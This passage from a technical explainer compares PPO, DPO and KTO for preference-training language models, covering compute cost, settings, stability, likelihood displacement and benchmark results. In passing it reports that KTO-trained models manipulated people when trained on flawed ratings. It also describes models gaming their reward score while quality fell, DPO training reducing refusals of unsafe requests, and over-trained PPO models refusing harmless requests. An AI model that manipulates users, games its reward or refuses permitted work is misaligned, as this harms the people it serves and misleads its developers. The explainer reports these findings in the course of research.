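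Converting conversations can also lose information. Ludwig's *LLM Alignment with Preference Learning*, a guide to an open-source training tool, includes a script for a public dataset of conversations that keeps only the user's last message as the prompt. If that message is "Can you make it shorter?", the policy is trained on two answers without the text they were meant to shorten.

Each KTO microbatch must hold at least two examples, and preferably four. When memory is limited, developers often add up the gradients from several small microbatches before updating the policy. This makes the effective batch larger, but KTO still estimates each reference point from a single microbatch. Ludwig's KTO example adds up the gradients from eight microbatches of two examples each. Its effective batch is 16, but each reference point comes from only two mismatched pairs.

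A check before the first update can catch some of these mistakes. The policy and the reference model are identical at that point, so every DPO pair should have a loss of 0.693, every KTO example a loss of 0.5 (with both weights at 1), and every token in PPO a ratio of 1. Other values suggest that dropout is on or the program loaded the wrong reference model. The check can't detect errors in masking or averaging, because identical models give log-ratios of zero however the code masks or averages them.

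### How long training takes

Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with both PPO and DPO. PPO took three days on a size-256 pod of TPUv3s, Google's AI chips, and training the reward model took roughly another 10 hours. DPO took 9 hours, even though it made three passes through the data and PPO made one.

These times don't give an exact ratio of machine time, and Ivison and colleagues did not measure the total computation for either method. They used pods of size 256 and 128 but did not say which one ran DPO. They also list the same PPO set-up as taking 60 hours, so "three days" may be rounded up. Depending on these details, PPO used between 7 and 16 times as much machine time as DPO, not counting the reward model.

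Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's 60-hour run. PPO took nearly four minutes per batch of 64 responses. Everything other than generation took at most 3 hours in total, less than DPO's entire run.

Hardware can generate many responses together almost as quickly as a few. The researchers therefore tried larger batches of prompts, while keeping the number of gradient steps the same:

| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Average score |
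|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The largest saving, from 60 hours to 12, came with a drop of 0.6 points in the average score. With larger batches, the last responses are slightly out of date by the time training reaches them. This probably explains the drop, though a difference that small could also be partly chance.

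Faster generation software would shorten the run without making the responses outdated. If it generated responses ten times as fast, the 60-hour run would take less than 9 hours, about as long as DPO. Training the reward model would then take longer than PPO itself. These projections are simple arithmetic from one 2024 set-up, which limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Longer responses, such as long chains of reasoning, would take more time to generate.

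DPO runs on much smaller hardware. Liao and colleagues needed nearly 8 hours on four A800 graphics cards to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one pass through UltraFeedback. KTO should take up to 50% longer on the same responses because it needs extra forward passes for the reference point.

Developers usually need several runs, however, to try different settings. Testing each combination of three betas and three learning rates takes nine runs, or about three days on Liao and colleagues' hardware. PPO also needs tuning, and each of its runs takes more compute.

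### Settings to start from

The table gives settings that researchers have used or recommended for training all of a model's weights. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the weights.

| | PPO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (inventors); at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ with beta at 0.1 (Hugging Face) |
| Beta | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.1 after SFT |
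| Batch size | 64 to 512 prompts | 128 pairs | 16 to 128 responses |
| Passes through the data | 1 or more | 1 to 3 | 1, or more for small datasets |
| Other settings | Epsilon 0.2, lambda 0.95, no discounting, value-loss weight 0.1, sampling temperature 0.7 | None | Both weights 1 if the labels are balanced |

Huang and colleagues list 14 settings for PPO and five for DPO, but many of the PPO values have become standard, which makes PPO easier to set up than the count suggests. They chose the same beta, epsilon, lambda, discount factor, value-loss weight and sampling temperature as Ivison and colleagues. The two groups differed mainly in the learning rate, the batch size, and how often they reused each batch and each prompt.

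For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and betas of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a beta of 0.01 worked best. Ludwig's default beta is 0.1, ten times the value that worked best for them.

Recommendations for KTO's learning rate conflict. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO was more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that its best rate was usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. They recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and list that rate with a beta of 0.1 for Llama-3 8B without SFT. Hugging Face recommends at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when beta is 0.1. A developer could reasonably try both rates.

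Comparisons of DPO and KTO can depend on the learning rate. Liao and colleagues tuned every baseline's learning rate between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, a range that includes the usual rate for DPO but not the one KTO's inventors, Ethayarajh and colleagues, recommend. In their own main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for all methods to keep the comparison fair, which may have understated KTO's performance.

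Small adapters need higher learning rates because only their few new parameters are trained. Hugging Face suggests about 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO with an adapter. Ludwig's adapter example uses a twentieth of that, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for both DPO and KTO. A developer who copies Ludwig's settings may conclude that the method has little effect, when the learning rate was too low to change the weights much.

### What the libraries support

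Few developers now write these training loops themselves. With Hugging Face's TRL library, a DPO run can take fewer than ten lines of code, most of which specify the model and dataset. KTO is about as simple, and the library splits preference pairs into labelled responses if necessary. In Ludwig, switching from DPO to KTO means changing a block of settings and converting the data.

These tools now support PPO less well than DPO and KTO. In June 2026, the list of trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL* marked PPO and KTO as experimental, while DPO, GRPO and RLOO had full support. By August, KTO had full support too. Full support means that the programming interface is settled, not that training is stable. In the same list, five of the six online trainers supported vLLM, a fast text-generation engine. The PPO trainer did not, so it lacked the speed-up that would help it most. Ludwig offers DPO, KTO,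 ORPO and GRPO, but not PPO.

Besides TRL and Ludwig, there are also OpenRLHF and verl, two libraries for large-scale reinforcement learning. Both began with PPO as a central method and combine training with fast generation.

Developers also still use online training. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains that methods such as GRPO made sampling important again. GRPO is simpler to code than PPO, but it still has to generate responses during training, which took up most of PPO's time.

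## How stable is each method in training?

Comparison tables usually rate PPO as unstable and DPO and KTO as stable. The word can refer to at least four different problems, and the rating fits only one of them well:

| | PPO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the run collapse? | Sometimes, especially if a standard step is missing | Less often, but it happens | Few reports |
| Do the settings matter much? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
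| Does the policy drift where the data say nothing? | Less, because of the KL penalty | Yes | Little tested |
| Does quality fall while the training score improves? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but little tested |

The evidence on KTO is much thinner than on PPO and DPO, and a large part of it comes from KTO's inventors.

### Collapsed runs

A run collapses when the model ends up much worse than it began, for instance by writing meaningless text. PPO's reputation comes mostly from failures of this kind. In 2024 Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. They began with a basic version of PPO and added three techniques one after another:

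| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

*Share of problems that the model solved within five attempts.*

Basic PPO cut the SFT model's score on introductory problems by more than half, to 18.0%. Adding advantage normalisation (also called whitening) recovered nearly all of the loss. All five PPO implementations in Ivison and colleagues' comparison include it, so the drop shows how badly PPO can fail without a standard step and is weaker evidence about a typical run.

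The same basic version worked well on dialogue. It raised the score given by a separate reward model from 0.532 to 0.706, and the three techniques together added only 0.012 more. The type of reward may explain the difference. A reward model gives every response a graded score, whereas a program on APPS earned nothing unless it passed every test. The SFT model solved 3.9% of competition problems within five attempts, so a single attempt succeeded between 0.8% and 3.9% of the time. A batch of 64 such problems would contain between 0.5 and 2.5 successes on average, which is very little to learn from. This would explain why larger batches helped most on code.

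Some damage shows up only on certain measures. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, basic PPO raised the share solved within 10 attempts from 0.9% to 4.3%, but lowered the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 7.7%. The model became more reliable on some problems but lost the ability to solve others.

Ivison and colleagues had a PPO set-up that trained reliably, but several changes made it unstable. Going through the prompts up to three times brought no improvement and occasionally made training collapse. Reusing each batch of responses for several rounds of updates also made training unstable.

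A third failure appeared when the researchers enlarged the batches from 64 to 512 prompts to save time, so that the policy took eight gradient steps per batch. Most PPO programs compute the old policy's log-probabilities and the value model's predictions once per batch, so both were out of date by the later steps. Training became severely unstable, and the researchers traced the problem to the value model, which did not learn fast enough to provide reliable advantages. Recomputing both quantities just before each step made training stable. It also made the probability ratio 1 at every step, so the clip, PPO's main safeguard, had no effect.

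Repeated updates are not always harmful. InstructGPT's developers took eight steps per batch. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model under 15 combinations of settings. The run that reused each batch most often, six times, earned the most reward, but they considered it too noisy to include in their main results.

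DPO can collapse too. Xu and colleagues used it to train the 34-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests. In their tests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 10 of them. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised the figure to 22.4%. After one pass through the data, the DPO model solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless fragments. Iterated DPO reached 3.2%. These results come from one dataset and a 2023 model, but the collapse is worse than any in the PPO experiments above.

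The usual stability rating is partly right about collapse, because PPO has more parts that can fail, and several have failed even for careful practitioners. DPO and KTO don't use a value model, which can lag behind the policy, or responses generated during training, which can become outdated as the policy changes. However, training with DPO's loss can still produce a useless model.

### Settings and random seeds

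A method might never collapse and still give good results only with carefully chosen settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this for PPO, DPO and GRPO, the relative of PPO that has no value model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be safer, using a dataset called BeaverTails, and the 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. For each run they recorded the largest rise in average reward while the KL divergence stayed below a fixed limit:

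| | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.92–2.08 (13 runs) | 0.01–0.21 (15 runs) |
| DPO | 0.51–1.69 (18 runs) | 0.04–0.22 (18 runs) |
| GRPO | 1.89–2.12 (13 runs) | 0.18–0.28 (15 runs) |

*Lowest and highest reward gain across the settings tried.*

On safety, the worst DPO run scored 30% as high as the best, compared with 44% for PPO. On summarisation, PPO's results varied more, and three of its 15 runs barely improved. These ranges don't show which method is more stable, because the researchers varied DPO's learning rate and beta over a full tenfold range but tried less regular combinations for PPO. However, they do show that DPO is sensitive to its settings.

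GRPO, which has no value model, varied much less than either. The value model may therefore cause a good part of PPO's sensitivity, although GRPO also had larger batches and several responses per prompt.

DPO's safety results show how its two main settings interact:

| | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta = 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Beta = 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
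| Beta = 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 1.38 |

*Reward gain on the safety task, averaged over two batch sizes.*

The learning rate hardly mattered when beta was 0.1, but DPO's best and worst results both came with beta at 0.01. A developer who wants a dependable run might therefore prefer the higher beta, even though it means giving up the best result. The learning rate that did best on safety, 1 × 10⁻⁷, did poorly on summarisation, with gains of 0.06 to 0.08 at every beta, compared with 0.18 to 0.22 for the two higher rates.

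KTO is most sensitive to the learning rate, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied beta and the weight on desirable examples, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as in their tests of KTO's design:

| Setting changed | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None (beta 0.1, both weights 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Beta = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Beta = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Desirable weight = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
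| Desirable weight = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| Desirable weight = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| Desirable weight = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Changing beta fiftyfold moved the BBH score by at most 3 points, but halving the desirable weight from 1 to 0.5 lowered it by 22 points. Only 2 of those points were lost between 1 and 0.75. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.6 to 57.4, so the BBH drop may reflect a change in how the model reasons or presents its answers more than a loss of knowledge.

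A weight of 1.33 is within the range that KTO's inventors recommend, but the model trained with it scored 7 points below the default on BBH and slightly below the SFT model's 46.3. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between identical runs, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

Repeating a run with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, shows how much results vary by chance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran PPO with five seeds and scored each run by the area under its curve of reward against KL divergence. On safety, the scores ranged from 4.8 to 5.1. On summarisation, four runs scored between 2.2 and 2.4 and one scored 1.7. With good settings, PPO therefore gave fairly repeatable results on both tasks.

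DPO was stable in a narrower test. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to describe its own activations in words. Across five seeds, DPO raised the score for capturing the gist by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

The most useful comparison of DPO and KTO comes from Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters five times with each method, using small adapters. They tested the models on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, and measured how often the models ranked pairs of responses correctly.

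| | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Ranking mathematical responses | 2.0, 2.3, 8.8 | 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 |
| Ranking UltraFeedback responses | 0.5, 4.8, 2.8 | 1.1, 2.0, 1.5 |

*Standard deviation across five seeds, in percentage points, for each of the three models.*

KTO varied less than DPO in six of the nine cases, and in one of those DPO's spread was eight times KTO's. That fits KTO's loss, in which extreme examples stop affecting the update. But a standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate, and the true value could easily be half or twice as large. On IFEval, where KTO varied more than DPO for two models, DPO improved on SFT by only 0.8 to 2.0 points and KTO by 0.6 to 1.9. A single run could therefore easily rank the two methods wrongly.

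### Can DPO favour a response it has never seen?

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, and only on the difference between their log-ratios. Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain one comparison, between a preferred and a rejected response, and nothing about the third:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
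| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a is the probability of the preferred response and b that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss is lowest whenever b is zero, regardless of how the rest of the probability is distributed. DPO could therefore give a 90% probability to a response that nobody has judged. PPO could not, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

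The example proves less than it seems to because it relies on a reference probability of exactly zero. This breaks an assumption of DPO's derivation, and language models give every response some probability. If the reference model instead gives the unseen response a probability of 0.001 and the other two 0.4995 each, PPO can also reach the bad policy when the reward model overrates the unseen response. With beta at 0.1, scoring the unseen response 0.84 points above the preferred one makes it nine times as probable as the preferred one, and the single comparison in the data doesn't rule out such a score.

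The bad policy is also an exact minimum of the loss, but reaching an exact minimum requires an infinite margin, which no real training run achieves. The direction of training is therefore what matters. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, DPO would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the unseen one's unchanged. This would move the policy away from the bad one. Once the two scores had each moved by 2, the preferred response would have a probability of 98% and the unseen response's probability would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.03%.

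Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example that doesn't require an infinite margin. Two labellers disagree about the same pair, so the loss is lowest when both responses have equal log-ratios. If the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 5% has the same loss as one that gives each 50%. But DPO starts with equal log-ratios, so training would not change the policy in this example.

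In a real network, however, responses share the same weights, so training also changes the probabilities of responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model had similar errors, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, and DPO and two related losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

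### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied how the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall in language models while the training loss improves. They call this *likelihood displacement*.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 (averaged over ten prompts), and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The model had learned to rank "No" above "Never", which became even less likely, but it now gave the opposite answer.

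The cause lies in how a network chooses its next token. It summarises the text so far as a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and compares this with a stored list, or vector, for each token. The better the match, the higher the token's score. DPO moves the hidden state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's, so the score of any token z changes in proportion to

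$$\mathbf{w}_z\cdot(\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{preferred}}-\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{rejected}})$$

where **w** is a token's vector. Suppose these vectors had only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how plain it is. Subtracting "Never" (3, 0) from "No" (2, 1) leaves (−1, 1), which means "less negative and plainer". "Yes" fits that description better than "No" does:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
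|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

"No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. The numbers are invented, and training a real network also changes the token vectors, but the example shows why similar responses are the most dangerous. The parts they share cancel out, so training acts only on the differences between them.

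For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If **p** is the sum of the hidden states along the preferred response and **q** the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

A high score predicts more displacement. Researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement.

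The most worrying result is that training models with DPO to prefer refusals made them refuse fewer unsafe requests. The researchers started with models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two responses to each request to make the training pairs. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the unsafe requests, down from 74.4%, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals also fell on requests outside the training data. The models had written these responses themselves, so training on another model's text can't explain the failure.

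Two repairs worked in this experiment. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred responses, prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) raised refusals further. However, filtering meant discarding most of the data, because displacement returned when the researchers kept more than about 15% of it. A simpler lesson is to avoid pairs in which both responses are good or bad in the same way. Displacement may also partly explain why removing such pairs helped DPO in Xu and colleagues' earlier safety experiments.

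A fall in the preferred responses' probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on those same responses. If it has learned to write responses like them, their average log-ratio is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

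A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, quality first rose and then declined as the preferred responses became less likely. Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where the probability may shift to other good answers.

They left KTO for later work. KTO does little to stop a desirable response from becoming less likely along with a similar undesirable one, even though its loss rewards the desirable response for its own log-ratio and not only for its lead over another response. In the running example, good response A and bad response B have log-ratios of +2 and −1, and their KTO losses add up to 0.925 with the reference point at 0.4. If both log-ratios fall by 5 and the reference point stays the same, the total rises only to 0.929, because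 B's loss falls by almost as much as A's rises. Even a fall of 20 raises the total only to 0.968.

On drift, the usual rating is close to backwards, since PPO's KL penalty covers new responses and DPO's loss on stored pairs does not.

### When the score improves and the model gets worse

PPO's sampling has a weakness of its own, because the reward model has to judge responses unlike those it learned from. *Over-optimisation* is a fall in true quality while the score used in training keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one fixed reward model stand in for people. Its judgements served to train a second reward model, and they optimised against the second while tracking the score from the first. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true gain follows a curve of the form

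$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain grows at first, peaks when log d reaches a/b − 1, and then shrinks. It is back to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which corresponds to a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

A low beta makes errors in the reward more harmful. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.3 points, the best policy for the shared objective makes that response 20 times too probable relative to correctly scored ones when beta is 0.1. With InstructGPT's beta of 0.02, the factor would be about 3 million, although real runs stop well before they reach the best policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward can grow exponentially in this way. They also prove that averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and cancel out,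 but not if the models share errors.

Developers therefore have to stop PPO at the right distance from the reference model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), which compared PPO, DPO, KTO and another method, kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because the model refused many more harmless requests above that level. Ivison and colleagues found that the right beta depends on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, lowering beta caused large drops in average performance, but with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO performed better at a lower beta.

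In their longest PPO run, which made three passes through the prompts, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass and the IFEval score after half a pass. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the benchmark and the reward model gave high scores to the same kinds of responses. Anyone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have concluded that longer training was better.

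DPO over-optimises much as methods with a separate reward model do, even though it has no such model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained summarisation models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a low beta often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model.

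The PPO curve also fitted these results well when win rates replaced true reward. This is only weak evidence of a shared law, because an ordinary quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Neither DPO's training loss nor the share of pairs that its implicit reward ordered correctly had much relation to the win rate. DPO's reputation for stability is probably most misleading here, because the loss can fall smoothly while the model deteriorates.

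Part of the cause is that, with one label per pair, nothing in DPO's objective stops the margin from widening. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane found that the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. Contradictory labels limit the margin, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In a smaller experiment, flipping 5% of the labels reduced the final difference from 1,041 to 114, and flipping 20% reduced it to 64. Both reduced values were still four to five times as large as the simple theory predicts.

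Researchers have proposed several ways to restrain DPO:

- *A fixed target.* Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found IPO, which aims for a set margin, less prone to over-optimisation, and their largest IPO model showed little or none.
- *Label smoothing.* The loss treats a small share of labels as if they were wrong, which also gives the margin a limit. In Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane's experiments this lowered DPO's IFEval score by about 1 point on average, so a bounded margin does not guarantee a better model.
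- *A length penalty.* DPO tends to produce longer and longer responses, because people and automated judges often prefer longer answers and the policy exaggerates the pattern. In the summarisation experiments, a penalty on length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

The length penalty probably failed because the policy can use shortcuts other than length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in the smallest model and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suspect that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, relies on the simplest pattern in the data. Saving checkpoints during training and testing them on several unrelated benchmarks is a cruder remedy, but it works for any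 of the three methods.

KTO's updates shrink once a response is far from the reference point, which should slow over-optimisation. This does not protect against consistently wrong feedback, such as the simulated user ratings that led models trained with KTO to manipulate people.

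## Which method produces better models?

In published tests, PPO has usually beaten DPO trained on stored responses, slightly on general benchmarks and by more on programming. DPO and KTO usually score within a few points of each other, and which one scores higher depends on the model, task and settings. The tests cover models of up to 34 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. In several tests, the data or the learning rate mattered more than the method.

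### PPO against DPO in 2023 and 2024

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they tested it on three tasks. In the simplest, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot the reward each method earned at each KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the most at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

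The second task was summarising Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO's beta was barely tuned, so more tuning might have widened the lead.

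The third task, dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, is little help in judging PPO because the researchers didn't train a PPO model for it, and the public one they tried did no better than the base model.

A year later, Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a more carefully built version of PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, a set of human-labelled conversations from Anthropic, and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses. PPO won 42 of 100 comparisons with DPO, lost 30 and tied 28. Without the ties, PPO's win rate was 58%, the same as DPO's in the 2023 human comparison. Two equally good methods would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

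The gap was much wider on programming. In the experiment where DPO collapsed, PPO solved 22.4% of CodeContests problems and DPO solved none. The SFT model had already solved 15.2%, so PPO's improvement accounts for only about 7 points of the gap. On APPS, the other set of programming problems, PPO failed to beat SFT with a 7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a weaker model solves too few problems to learn from its successes.

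Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each of five preference datasets, once with PPO and once with DPO, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness.

The 2.3-point safety lead is an average over five datasets, and nearly all of it comes from one of them, Chatbot Arena. On the other four, the two methods were about equally safe. The overall lead of 0.7 points is also small, only slightly more than the 0.6 points PPO lost in the same project when the researchers enlarged its batches to save time.

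Better preference data improved the models more than the choice of algorithm did, raising scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Lambert, who worked on the study, writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points. After that, neither a larger reward model nor more reasoning prompts brought a reliable gain. He also describes the PPO models as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", although they scored highly on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval. A model can therefore lead on a benchmark with an automated judge and still have faults that users would notice quickly.

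### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, found its largest published lead in 2024. Models trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5 on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. KTO also led on BBH, but the two methods were less than a point apart on tests of general knowledge and programming.

DPO may not have had an equal chance. The researchers published results for at least seven settings of KTO on this data but only one for DPO. Those seven KTO settings scored between 43.0 and 54.0 on GSM8K, so even the worst beat DPO. A better setting for DPO might still have narrowed the gap. Ivison and colleagues got their best DPO results with a beta of 0.01 and three passes through the data, but this comparison used only one pass. DPO improved on the SFT model by just one point here, perhaps because DPO suits mathematics badly or because the run was too short.

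The KTO paper's main experiments test PPO only in an offline variant with fixed rewards of +1 and −1, so they don't show how KTO compares with full PPO.

Later studies by other researchers have found much smaller differences between KTO and DPO. In August 2026, Nechnech and colleagues published a comparison of the two methods on programming as part of their work on function-level labels. Each model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, and the researchers kept at most one that passed the tests and at most one that failed. They trained the model on these solutions with ordinary KTO and with DPO, using small adapters both times. For the Qwen models, they also added verified reference solutions to the data.

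| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.1 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 49.6 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 53.7 | 54.1 | 54.5 |

*Percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven programming benchmarks.*

Across the four models and seven benchmarks, KTO scored higher in 12 cases and DPO in 8, with 8 ties. Many of the gaps are tiny. For example, KTO's lead with DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench Hard (12.2% against 11.5%) is one problem out of 148. Neither method improved any model's average by more than 1.4 points, so there was little room for them to differ.

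The researchers also repeated the KTO run on the 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. KTO's original run had scored 11.6% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, compared with 11.2% for DPO's single run. With the three seeds, KTO averaged 10.9%, which is below DPO's score.

DPO and KTO drew on the same pool of solutions, but KTO could also use the unpaired ones. KTO's learning rate was also twice DPO's. The difference in the amount of training data can be large. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, a July 2026 paper on selecting training data, KTO trained on all 1,871 labelled responses in the pool. Only 614 prompts had both a desirable and an undesirable response, which gave DPO 742 pairs and left at least 387 responses unused. The paper notes that its results therefore don't compare the methods at equal sample sizes. A developer with such a pool may reasonably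 count the extra data as an advantage of KTO, but it comes from the data format, not the loss.

### How the order changes with model size

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) varied the size of the model but kept the data and most settings the same. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. DPO and KTO used the models' own correct and incorrect answers to GSM8K's training problems, while SFT used the reference solutions.

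| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |

*GSM8K accuracy in per cent, by number of parameters.*

KTO led by 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trailed by 3.6 at 7 billion. Plain SFT beat both methods at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but was well behind at 7 billion.

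The low scores at 3 billion parameters come largely from formatting. The untrained model solved 62.9% of the problems when the scorer accepted answers in any form, but only 10.7% when it accepted only the required format. The differences between methods in this table therefore partly reflect how well each method taught the model to format its answers.

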